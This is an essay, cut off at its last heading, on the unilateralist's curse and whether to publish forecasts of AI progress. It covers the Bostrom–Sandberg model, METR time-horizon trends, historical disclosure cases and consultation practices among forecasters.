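# The unilateralist's curse and the publication of AI forecasts

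## What is at stake in publishing an AI forecast

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one well-meaning member can act alone on their own estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They had in mind cases such as a team of scientists deciding whether to publish a discovery that could help someone build a biological weapon, where one member can decide for everyone by disclosing it. Forecasts of AI progress may be another such case. Several people can learn at about the same time that AI is advancing faster than the public believes, and any of them can announce it. Some of them worry that the announcement would speed up progress further.

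### Trends and forecasts

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the date depends on how that level is defined. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a recent forecast from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best humans with no AI.

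A trend analysis measures how some quantity in AI, such as computing power or task length, has changed over time. Analysts often, but not always, extend the trend into the future. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

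*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times the ones who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a task takes humans. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. In the November update, the best public models reached about 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year.

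Most of METR's tasks, however, are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can grade. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company and finds that, at an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times too long.

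METR's evidence for the doubling time of its time horizons is firmer than its evidence for their current length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those timings, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

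To turn this trend into a forecast, a forecaster has to choose the task length that counts as the ability in question and assume the trend will continue. Suppose the ability is finishing a project that would take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, giving a date of autumn 2028. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that slower pace, the date would be 2030.

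Professional forecasters reason in the same way, but more carefully. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a faster doubling time and partly because he decided that a horizon of one year would be enough, where he had previously thought three were necessary. The second change was a judgment that trend data could not settle.

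Forecasts also become outdated quickly, though some later look accurate again. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours, measured on a new and harder set of tasks, makes the original guess look fairly accurate.

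### Who publishes, and whose permission they need

People in quite different positions write AI forecasts. Some work at research institutes such as Epoch AI, whose *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Others work at evaluators such as METR. Funders produce forecasts too, and Cotra wrote a long, widely read one in 2020 while working for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Independent writers, some of them pseudonymous, build forecasts in spreadsheets and publish them on blogs.

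Almost no one who publishes an AI forecast needs anyone's permission. Once a model is public, METR's policy is to publish any time-horizon estimate it can stand behind. It also puts its analysis code and raw data online, so an outsider can redo the calculations and post the result on a forum, as ErnestScribbler did.

Permission mattered in one recent case. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave METR access to internal data and kept the right to redact anything non-public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still published its main finding that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

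The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extended the finding. Cotra now worked at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, and wrote on a personal blog, stating that the opinions were not METR's. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast four days later. Anthropic controlled the raw evidence but could not control what outsiders predicted from the part it allowed to be published.

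### What publication might do

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as a correct recipe for a nerve agent. With AI forecasts, the feared harm is acceleration, meaning that the publication itself speeds up AI development.

The worry is that a forecast of rapid AI progress could help bring that progress about, leaving less time to learn how to control the technology. If a credible group shows that the length of task AI can handle is growing tenfold a year, investors might conclude that the payoff is near and put in more money, which would pay for more chips and researchers. A company that thought it had five years might decide it has two, and cut back on testing its models before release. Governments might start to treat AI as a race against a rival. Whether readers respond this strongly is disputed.

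A publication can also speed up AI development by revealing techniques. Anthropic defended its redactions by saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A doubling time alone reveals no technique, so a competitor who reads it learns that something is working but not what it is.

The hoped-for benefits also depend on readers reacting. A labour ministry that believes the forecast can plan for job losses before they happen. A safety researcher can replace a ten-year project with a two-year one. A forecast can also give legislators grounds to act. Lifland and colleagues used theirs to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

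Some safety decisions depend directly on such measurements. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation of the research is a plausible cause. Applying this rule requires a trend analysis, and outsiders can't check whether the company has applied it honestly unless somebody publishes such an analysis.

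Publishing a forecast may do good and harm at once, often through the same chart. The value of publishing, or *V*, is the true net effect of publication on the common good. Nobody can know *V* directly, so each forecaster has only an estimate of it.

### Five groups and one finding

Suppose the doubling time has dropped from 3.6 months to two, and five groups discover this separately from public data: a research institute, an evaluator, a funder's in-house team and two independent writers. All five care only about how things go for everyone, not about money or fame.

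The institute expects the news to set off a rush among investors, so it doesn't publish its draft. The evaluator, the funder and one of the writers agree and also keep quiet. None of the five knows about the others. The remaining writer thinks the news would finally make governments pay attention, and posts the chart one morning. By evening, everyone who follows AI has seen it.

Four of the five groups judged that the world was better off without the chart, but the fifth published it anyway. The result is the same as if all five had wanted to publish, because one group's silence doesn't cancel another's post. If the four were right and *V* was negative, publishing did harm even though most of the groups judged correctly and nobody was selfish. The writer made an honest mistake that any of the others could have made. With fifty groups instead of five, somebody would have been even more likely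 to make it.

But if the writer was right, the four groups' mistaken caution did no harm, because one publisher is enough to get a useful finding out. Mistakes against publishing mostly have no effect, unlike mistakes in favour of it, so the group as a whole leans towards publishing even when none of its members does.

Publishing an AI forecast is what Bostrom and colleagues call a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can carry out or block something whatever the others think. In their example, twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all twenty. The outcome depends on whoever has the highest estimate of the act's value, however sensible the average estimate may be. They show with a formal model that the risk of a harmful act grows with the number of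 people able to commit it. They add that the problem is milder where people can undo what was done, but people can do little to undo a chart that has been online for several days.

### Optimistic about what?

The unilateralist's curse is often summarized as the most optimistic member of the group deciding for everyone. In AI forecasting, "optimist" usually means someone who expects AI to turn out well, but here it means someone with a high estimate of *V*, the value of publishing. The forecaster with the highest estimate is the one who publishes, and that person may also be the most pessimistic in the group about AI.

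Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, combines a very grim view of AI with high hopes for disclosure. Mowshowitz, an independent writer, expects that everyone will likely die if AI starts improving itself as soon as the trend suggests. Yet Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic, and suggests that Congress should want to see the full version.

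The field's vocabulary can make worried forecasters sound optimistic. Lifland and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as "the most bullish of us", meaning that Kokotajlo expected powerful AI soonest. In the same post, they warn that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and say they hurried the post out because the topic was urgent.

Conversely, someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make everybody rich might withhold a striking forecast for fear that alarmed legislators would stop the work. For the purposes of the curse, that person is a pessimist because they expect publication to do harm.

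### What the fifth writer should have done

People who accept everything so far still disagree about what the writer with the chart should have done. Some would hold back, reasoning that one person's decision to publish changes the outcome only when everyone else has decided against it, and that this is a reason to doubt one's own enthusiasm. Others would first consult people who have the same finding or could assess it, and weigh their judgment in the decision. Still others would publish, because they think society needs to know how fast AI is moving and that a habit of silence among forecasters would do more harm than an occasional ill-judged post.

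## The case for holding back

The writer in the example published after honestly judging that the chart would probably do more good than harm. People who favour holding back think this reason is too weak when several others could have published the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues express this argument as a small mathematical model.

### How the risk grows with numbers

In the model, N forecasters have the same finding. Each forecaster's estimate of the value of publishing it equals the true value, V, plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and average zero for each forecaster. Each forecaster publishes if their own estimate is above zero.

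Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no greater than x, and suppose the finding is harmful, so that V is below zero. A forecaster publishes by mistake when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V. The chance of avoiding that mistake is F(−V) for one forecaster and F(−V)^N for all N of them. The harmful finding therefore comes out with probability

1 − F(−V)^N.

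If V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. A lone forecaster then publishes the harmful finding 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one forecaster publishes it is 29.2% with two forecasters and 49.9% with four, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as passing 50%. It reaches 57.8% with five and 82% with ten. The risk grows even though each forecaster is still right 84% of the time.

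*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a proof that the probability rises towards certainty as the group grows, unless the finding is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

The more harmful a finding is, the less likely it is to be published. Among five forecasters, a mildly harmful finding (V = −0.5) is published 84% of the time, but one with V = −2 is published only 11% of the time, and one with V = −3 less than 1%. The expected damage, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is greatest when V is close to −1, where the harm is about as large as the forecasters' uncertainty about it. Publishing AI forecasts could easily fall in that range, since thoughtful people disagree even on whether V is positive or negative.

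In practice, errors may also be biased in one direction. If people tend to overrate the benefits of acting, harmful findings are published even more often, though the 2013 version points out that this is a separate problem from the curse. Excessive caution would offset the curse in some cases, but as long as large errors remain possible, a big enough group will still contain someone who makes one. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on a different field, gives a reason to expect overoptimism: people tend to overrate ideas they came up with themselves. Forecasters may well overrate the good that publishing their own work would do.

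The same essay gives an example that doesn't assume a bell curve. Ten organisations each judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time, and any one of them can act alone. The chance that all ten avoid a harmful act is only about 35%. If careful checking cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%, still leaving about a one-in-four chance that at least one of them acts harmfully.

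### Auctions and juries

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. The more bidders there are, the more the highest estimate overshoots.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the winner's curse to people acting for the common good. In their model, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, so the forecaster who rates a finding most highly will, on average, value it at +0.16 when it is really worth −1. Publishing that finding would harm everyone, whereas an auction winner who overbids bears the loss alone.

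Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate, a practice called bid shading. Before bidding, they ask what the item would be worth if they won, since winning would mean everyone else had valued it less.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. This seems to conflict with the unilateralist's curse, but both results are true and hold for the same people. If five forecasters with the errors described above took a vote, a majority would favour publishing the harmful finding only 3.1% of the time. If each acted alone on the same opinions, at least one would publish it 57.8% of the time, because publication would depend on the highest estimate rather than the middle one.

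### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity." Someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everybody did the same. The principle also applies to people who can block something alone. It doesn't specify a method, but the paper describes three models for achieving this goal: collective deliberation, adjusting one's own estimate, and deferring to others in action.

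In collective deliberation, the people who could act share their data and reasoning before anyone does, in the hope of settling the disagreement. But communication takes time, and the people involved may not know who the others are. When the act is disclosure, consulting others may itself spread the information. The independent writer who asks others about a doubling time of two months reveals that figure to everyone asked. Even well-informed people who have talked at length often still disagree about whether a project is worth doing.

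Adjusting one's estimate is a form of epistemic deference, in which other people's judgment changes one's own belief. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two perfectly rational people start from the same assumptions, and each knows the other's current probability (and knows that the other knows theirs, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. Forecasters like that would all arrive at the same estimate of V, and the curse would disappear. But real people start from different assumptions, and they can rarely learn one another's honest probabilities. Bostrom and colleagues therefore turn to an adjustment that a forecaster can make without knowing what anybody else thinks.

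### How high to set the bar

The adjustment works like bid shading. A forecaster's choice settles the outcome only when nobody else publishes, so the forecaster should estimate the value of publication, V, assuming that everyone else has decided against it. That assumption lowers the estimate because the others had evidence too.

How bad the news is depends on what findings are usually worth. In the paper's example, V follows a bell curve across findings, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so harmful findings are as common as useful ones. Each estimate again has an error with standard deviation 1. Half of the variance in estimates then comes from error, so a forecaster should expect V to be only about half the estimate, or +0.5 if the estimate is +1. A lone forecaster can still publish whenever the estimate is positive, because the expected value of V is then positive too.

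Now suppose that every member of a group publishes only if their estimate is above some threshold T. To find the best T, imagine raising it very slightly. This changes the outcome only if one forecaster's estimate was right at T and all the others were below it. If findings in that situation are harmful on average, raising T helps. If they are useful on average, lowering it helps. At the best threshold they must be worth exactly nothing on average:

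E[V | own estimate = T, all others below T] = 0.

The left-hand side is the expected value of publishing when the forecaster's own estimate equals T and everyone else's is lower. For two forecasters, the solution is about 0.54. An estimate of 0.54 alone suggests that V is +0.27, but the other forecaster's lower estimate brings that down to zero. For four forecasters, the threshold is about 1, so a finding that one forecaster values at +1 and the other three value lower is worth nothing on average.

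The forecaster has to guess how many others have the finding, but a rough guess is enough because the threshold rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the number of forecasters grows. With five forecasters, it is only about 1.13.

This kind of caution also blocks some useful findings. If four forecasters each publish whenever their estimate is positive, they release a harmful finding (V = −1) 49.9% of the time and a useful one (V = +1) 99.9% of the time. If all four use a threshold of 1, those rates fall to 8.8% and 93.8%. So for every hundred findings of each kind, the higher threshold prevents the publication of about 41 harmful findings and about six useful ones.

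Findings that are only slightly useful are more likely to go unpublished. At V = +0.2, the chance of publication drops from 97% to 61%, although the world loses little each time. Someone who holds back can also change their mind when better evidence arrives, but published information can't be taken back. An UnHerd (2020) article about the curse compares it to toothpaste that has left the tube.

These figures depend on the assumption that harmful findings are as common as useful ones. If most findings were useful, the best threshold would be lower, and a group that kept it at 1 would give up good publications to prevent a few bad ones. The figures also depend on the forecasters not making the adjustment by themselves. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a blog post on the game theory, accepts the formal result but stresses that it describes people who make no allowance for the curse.

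Most people don't seem to make enough allowance for the curse. In *It Only Takes One*, Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with members of the public. In each, everyone who could bring about an event wanted the same thing but had different information about whether the event would help. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely to blame for a bad result, which sometimes led them to pass up an act that looked good. They usually still acted too often, but their dislike of blame reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. A handful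 of expert groups with a striking AI forecast may be in that position, in which case the naive model overstates how rashly they would behave.

### Letting somebody else decide

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could apply the threshold method properly, because people are bad at this sort of calculation and the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number. Moral deference, summed up in the paper as "comply in action, defy in thought," is easier. It requires people only to let others' judgment change what they do, not what they believe.

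In the simplest version, the tallest person able to act decides for everyone, using their own judgment, and everyone else does nothing. Height has nothing to do with wisdom, but the rule still removes the curse, because a single arbitrary person is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. Five forecasters who follow it publish a harmful finding as often as one forecaster would. The rule doesn't protect against the tallest person's own mistakes, though, and Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anybody to adopt it.

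They also suggest more practical rules, such as deferring to existing laws and customs that discourage people from acting alone. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals made a legally non-binding agreement to screen papers for information that could be misused and to get outside advice on publishing them. Where no such custom exists, people can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

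Another rule is to hold a majority vote and abide by the result, although people may disagree about who should vote. Those who can't organise a real vote can imagine one, and act only if they think a majority would be in favour. This works less well than a real vote because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. An imagined vote still helps if the most enthusiastic person realises that they are unusually enthusiastic.

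Bostrom and colleagues compare several of these strategies on a graph for a group of five. The table gives the underlying probabilities, calculated from the same assumptions. Its last column shows the average benefit over all findings, as a share of the benefit the group would get if it knew V exactly.

| Rule for five forecasters | Harmful finding (V = −1) comes out | Useful finding (V = +1) comes out | Share of best possible benefit |
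|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% | 53% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 71% |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 8.0% | 94.9% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 88% |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 98.7% | 91% |

A lone forecaster would also achieve 71%, since letting the tallest decide is the same as having one forecaster. Five well-meaning people who each follow their own judgment therefore do worse, on average, than any one of them would alone.

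Voting and sharing estimates work best, but both require the forecasters to find one another and talk. The threshold achieves most of the benefit without any contact, so it is the natural choice for the writer in the example, who didn't know that the other four groups existed.

### Two bombs and a virus

Bostrom and colleagues also offer historical cases. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger the split, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, set off the British atomic bomb project.

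Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. He then helped found the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His estimate of V had depended on a guess about how far Germany had got. AI forecasters face a similar difficulty when they judge whether their work will set off a race.

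In the other bomb case, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism in 1979, after a lawsuit in which they defended their decision to publish. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and all of them kept it secret. The staff thought that nuclear secrecy let a small security elite make policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb.

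Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to tell whether Rotblat or the magazine made the wrong choice. The hydrogen bomb also fits their model only loosely, since governments have reasons besides the common good for keeping weapons secret. In their clearest example of a harmful unilateral act, which doesn't involve information, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

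A more recent dispute concerns the horsepox virus, which doesn't cause disease in humans but is related to the virus that causes smallpox. Ryan Noyce and David Evans, virologists at the University of Alberta, built it from mail-order DNA fragments. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and a drug company issued a press release about it in March 2017. Two leading journals turned the paper down before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. Journals reject papers for many reasons, but one journal's refusal does little to prevent publication when researchers can submit to another.

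A month later Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred pursues research that should be left alone. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accepted that any method for making horsepox could also be used to make smallpox. But they argued that skilled scientists could already work out how to do it from published papers, and that their own paper wouldn't enable unskilled people to do it. They hoped that horsepox would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, and that the techniques would help against cancer and malaria.

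They had also told the World Health Organization of their plans, obtained their institution's approval and a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Most AI forecasters consult much less before posting a chart. This consultation also makes horsepox a doubtful example of the curse, which requires that other scientists could have done the same work but held back because they thought it too dangerous. Joshua Lewis and colleagues, who open with the same case, say only that others might have held back for that reason.

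### Where the curse matters most

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument and asked when it matters in practice. He observed that society already has many ways of containing the curse. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulphate particles, but it is hard to imagine one doing so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries would negotiate first, as they do over pollution, and while negotiating they would share information and compare their estimates.

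In some fields, acting on overoptimistic estimates is even useful. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such problems. Most new businesses fail, but a market economy still benefits from people starting them.

Armstrong concludes that the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, and names three kinds of situation. The first is a small chance of an extreme disaster. Such disasters happen too rarely for institutions to learn from them. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, for which scientists relied on review procedures designed for ordinary experiments. With little data, people also depend more on theory, so their estimates vary more and the curse gets worse.

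The second category is weak regulation. When companies added lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way of controlling pollution, so the designer should have been far more careful. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. It is most dangerous when a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as when a very large company releases a product to a huge number of people at once. Armstrong thought that future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, would belong in all three categories.

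The possibility of disaster also strengthens the case for holding back. In the basic model, forecasters are as likely to underestimate V by a given amount as to overestimate it, and harms are no larger than benefits. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue that uncertainty about how dangerous information is should usually make people more careful, because underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it. Applied to the model, their argument implies that if the worst outcomes are much worse than the best ones are good, the findings a forecaster would only just publish are worth less on average, so the threshold for publishing should be higher. However, they had in mind information that could help someone start a pandemic, and they also warn that secrecy can backfire.

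Armstrong, too, was writing about AI itself, not predictions of its progress. But forecasts lack the safeguards that make the curse manageable elsewhere. A drug with hidden side effects must go through years of testing before it reaches patients, whereas people can read a doubling time on a blog the same morning it is posted.

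## The case for consulting others first

A forecaster who follows a private threshold treats other people's silence as a judgment against publishing, without finding out what they think. But they may be silent for other reasons. An evaluator's staff may be busy with something else, or a funder's analyst may have worked out the new doubling time and not thought it worth a post. Asking them would show why they had not published.

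People who favour consultation think a forecaster should ask others before publishing, rather than decide alone or stay silent by default. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, groups that vote or share their estimates do better than groups whose members each apply a threshold in private. Consultation also allows a forecaster to publish a useful finding as soon as enough people agree that it is useful. Several people who measure and forecast AI progress have tried some form of consultation.

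### A funder asks 47 people

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, was planning to fund research on measuring and forecasting what systems built from large language models could do in the real world. Cotra expected the work to speed up AI, because better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investors, or help researchers improve their designs more quickly. Cotra thought the benefits outweighed this harm, because good measurements could persuade people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would allow safety precautions that depend on what models can do. Cotra ran a survey to check whether going ahead would be a case of the unilateralist's curse.

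The survey went to 47 fairly senior people who had spent several years working full-time on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. Cotra looked for people with opinions of their own and tried to cover the main camps, including academics, staff of AI companies, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. Each person received a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects Cotra hoped to fund. The main question was whether the programme would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else Cotra might do with the time. Cotra wanted to know whether a majority of informed people who cared about the risk would stop the programme.

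Thirty people replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Cotra concluded that 29 of the 30 wouldn't vote to stop the programme, although this counts the four undecided people as willing to let it proceed. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour.

Respondents' first reactions were more divided. Sixteen liked the idea at once and eleven felt torn, so at least nine of those who ended up in favour hadn't been keen at first.

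Nate Soares of MIRI, who chose "no idea", thought that tests of AI might create a false sense of security and might not measure what matters. Soares thought even accurate tests would help little because nobody has a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appear, and wanted the effort to go into hard limits on AI instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought the answer depended on how the money was spent. Paying $5 million to train an advanced model on many different games seemed bad to Habryka, but smaller experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably worth it. The one person who leaned negative isn't among the eight who let Cotra publish their answers, so that person's reasons are unknown.

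When the results came out, one reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had apparently picked the people to ask, and opened the request with the words "I want to launch". The objection is serious. The replies weren't anonymous, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason not to tell the funder that its plan was harmful. The request also stated Cotra's conclusion before asking for anyone else's, and all the respondents read the same summary. If that summary misled them, they may all have made the same mistake, and giving it to more people wouldn't have corrected it.

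Still, the survey could have produced a clear warning but didn't, and people such as Soares were willing to criticize under their own names. An anonymous survey run by someone else would have removed much of the doubt with little effort.

### A right to object

Epoch AI had a standing rule when it started in 2022. *Announcing Epoch* described its plan to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A reader asked how Epoch would avoid stirring up excitement about ever larger models, and noted that *The Economist* had already presented its data under the title "The blessings of scale".

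Epoch replied that any staff member could object when it announced plans to publish something. An objection started a discussion but wasn't a veto. Epoch would hold the work back if the staff concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits, and if they couldn't agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

The reader then asked how often anyone had objected. Epoch replied in *Announcing Epoch* that it recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces of work, none of which led to a substantive change. But at least three times, the group had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The discussions therefore seem to have mattered less than the staff's habit of anticipating trouble. This makes the rule's effect hard to judge, because outsiders can't see projects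 that the staff abandoned before starting them.

Written rules of this kind were rare. The AI safety company Conjecture published its own that summer, and remarked in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) that people had written a great deal about information that speeds up AI but had seldom turned their concerns into a policy.

Epoch may no longer follow its rule. Its current commitments, listed in Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, include publishing all research by default but no right to object. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, had already argued for more openness in 2022. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), he wrote that the organisation was neutral on whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that it would work on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down as long as their main purpose was public understanding. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists donations up to October 2026,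 gives the same policy and describes unpublished work, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics, as an exception. Epoch doesn't appear to have announced an end to the old rule, which may survive as an internal habit, but the organisation now describes its choices by a different test.

The old test, whether the harm outweighs the benefits, works only if colleagues roughly agree on what counts as harm. Someone who fears faster AI and someone who welcomes it could have the same evidence about a forecast's effects and still disagree about V. Such differences can be large even within a small organisation. Epoch's staff disagree about whether faster AI is good, and by 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its seven founders, had left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that produces data for automating work.

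### A draft with a request attached

Forecasters can also ask others whether a forecast is right, before anyone asks whether it is dangerous. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra posted a draft of the long timelines report for comments on a forum for AI safety researchers. Anyone who saw the post could open the draft and look up other people's forecasts for the numbers in its model. Cotra warned that many of the estimates were still changing.

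Cotra also asked readers not to share the draft widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter. Cotra's stated reasons were that the conclusions didn't yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the report might contain errors. Cotra didn't give acceleration as a reason.

This arrangement lets knowledgeable people find mistakes before a provisional number starts to circulate without its caveats. It relies on goodwill, because any reader could have posted the charts. It protects only against the harm a wrong forecast would do. If an accurate forecast would set off a race, checking it thoroughly makes matters worse, since investors and rival companies will find it more convincing.

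### Committees and payments

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more formal process, in which a committee would decide whether researchers may withhold something on the grounds that it is dangerous. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. To approve a restriction, they would have to write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether they could reduce the harm another way, how much they would release, and when they would reconsider. Leaving out any of these would itself be a reason not to allow the restriction.

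The members would sign a public log entry recording that they had withheld something. Anyone could challenge the decision, which would then go to a committee with at least half its members new to the case. Navaie also allows publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release as options between full publication and secrecy. This procedure requires the people who want to withhold something to justify it, whereas the principle of conformity requires the person who wants to publish alone to meet a higher standard.

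Navaie wrote the procedure for safety research, and parts of it would work badly for forecasts. A researcher can describe an attack on an AI system and leave out the dangerous details, but the sensitive part of a forecast is usually its headline number. The public log would also be a problem, because if a well-known forecasting group announced that it was withholding a timeline forecast because publication might set off a race, people would conclude that the date was close. A short delay is more practical. Three months would be most of a doubling at METR's current rate, and by then the warning might have lost much of its value.

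A committee also does nothing for a researcher who stays quiet and then watches somebody else take the credit. niplav, a pseudonymous writer, worked with a co-author on a scheme for paying such people, which they called "Bad I.D.E.A." The researcher writes a description of the hazardous idea and computes its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that identifies the text without revealing it. The organisation running the scheme receives only the hash. If the idea later becomes public, the researcher hands over the description, and the organisation checks it against the hash, judges how dangerous the idea was, and pays a reward. Their suggested formula is

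reward = d·t/n + p·√d,

where d is the danger of the idea, t is how long the researcher kept it secret, n is the number of people who found it, and p is the chance that someone else would have found it anyway. Dividing by n discourages researchers from passing the idea around.

People might look for hazards in order to be paid for hiding them. The co-authors' alternative formula therefore replaces the bonus at the end with a penalty, (1 − p)·√d, which is largest for ideas that nobody else would have found. They had spent about six hours on the scheme and offered it as a rough outline. They thought it would probably be harmful on balance in biosecurity but beneficial in AI capabilities research, where they considered the existing sharing norms too loose.

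Forecasters might value the hash more than the money. Someone who wants credit for noticing an acceleration first could register the forecast, keep quiet, and prove the date later. But a forecaster could register ten forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so the organisation would need to limit how many each person could submit.

### What the question gives away

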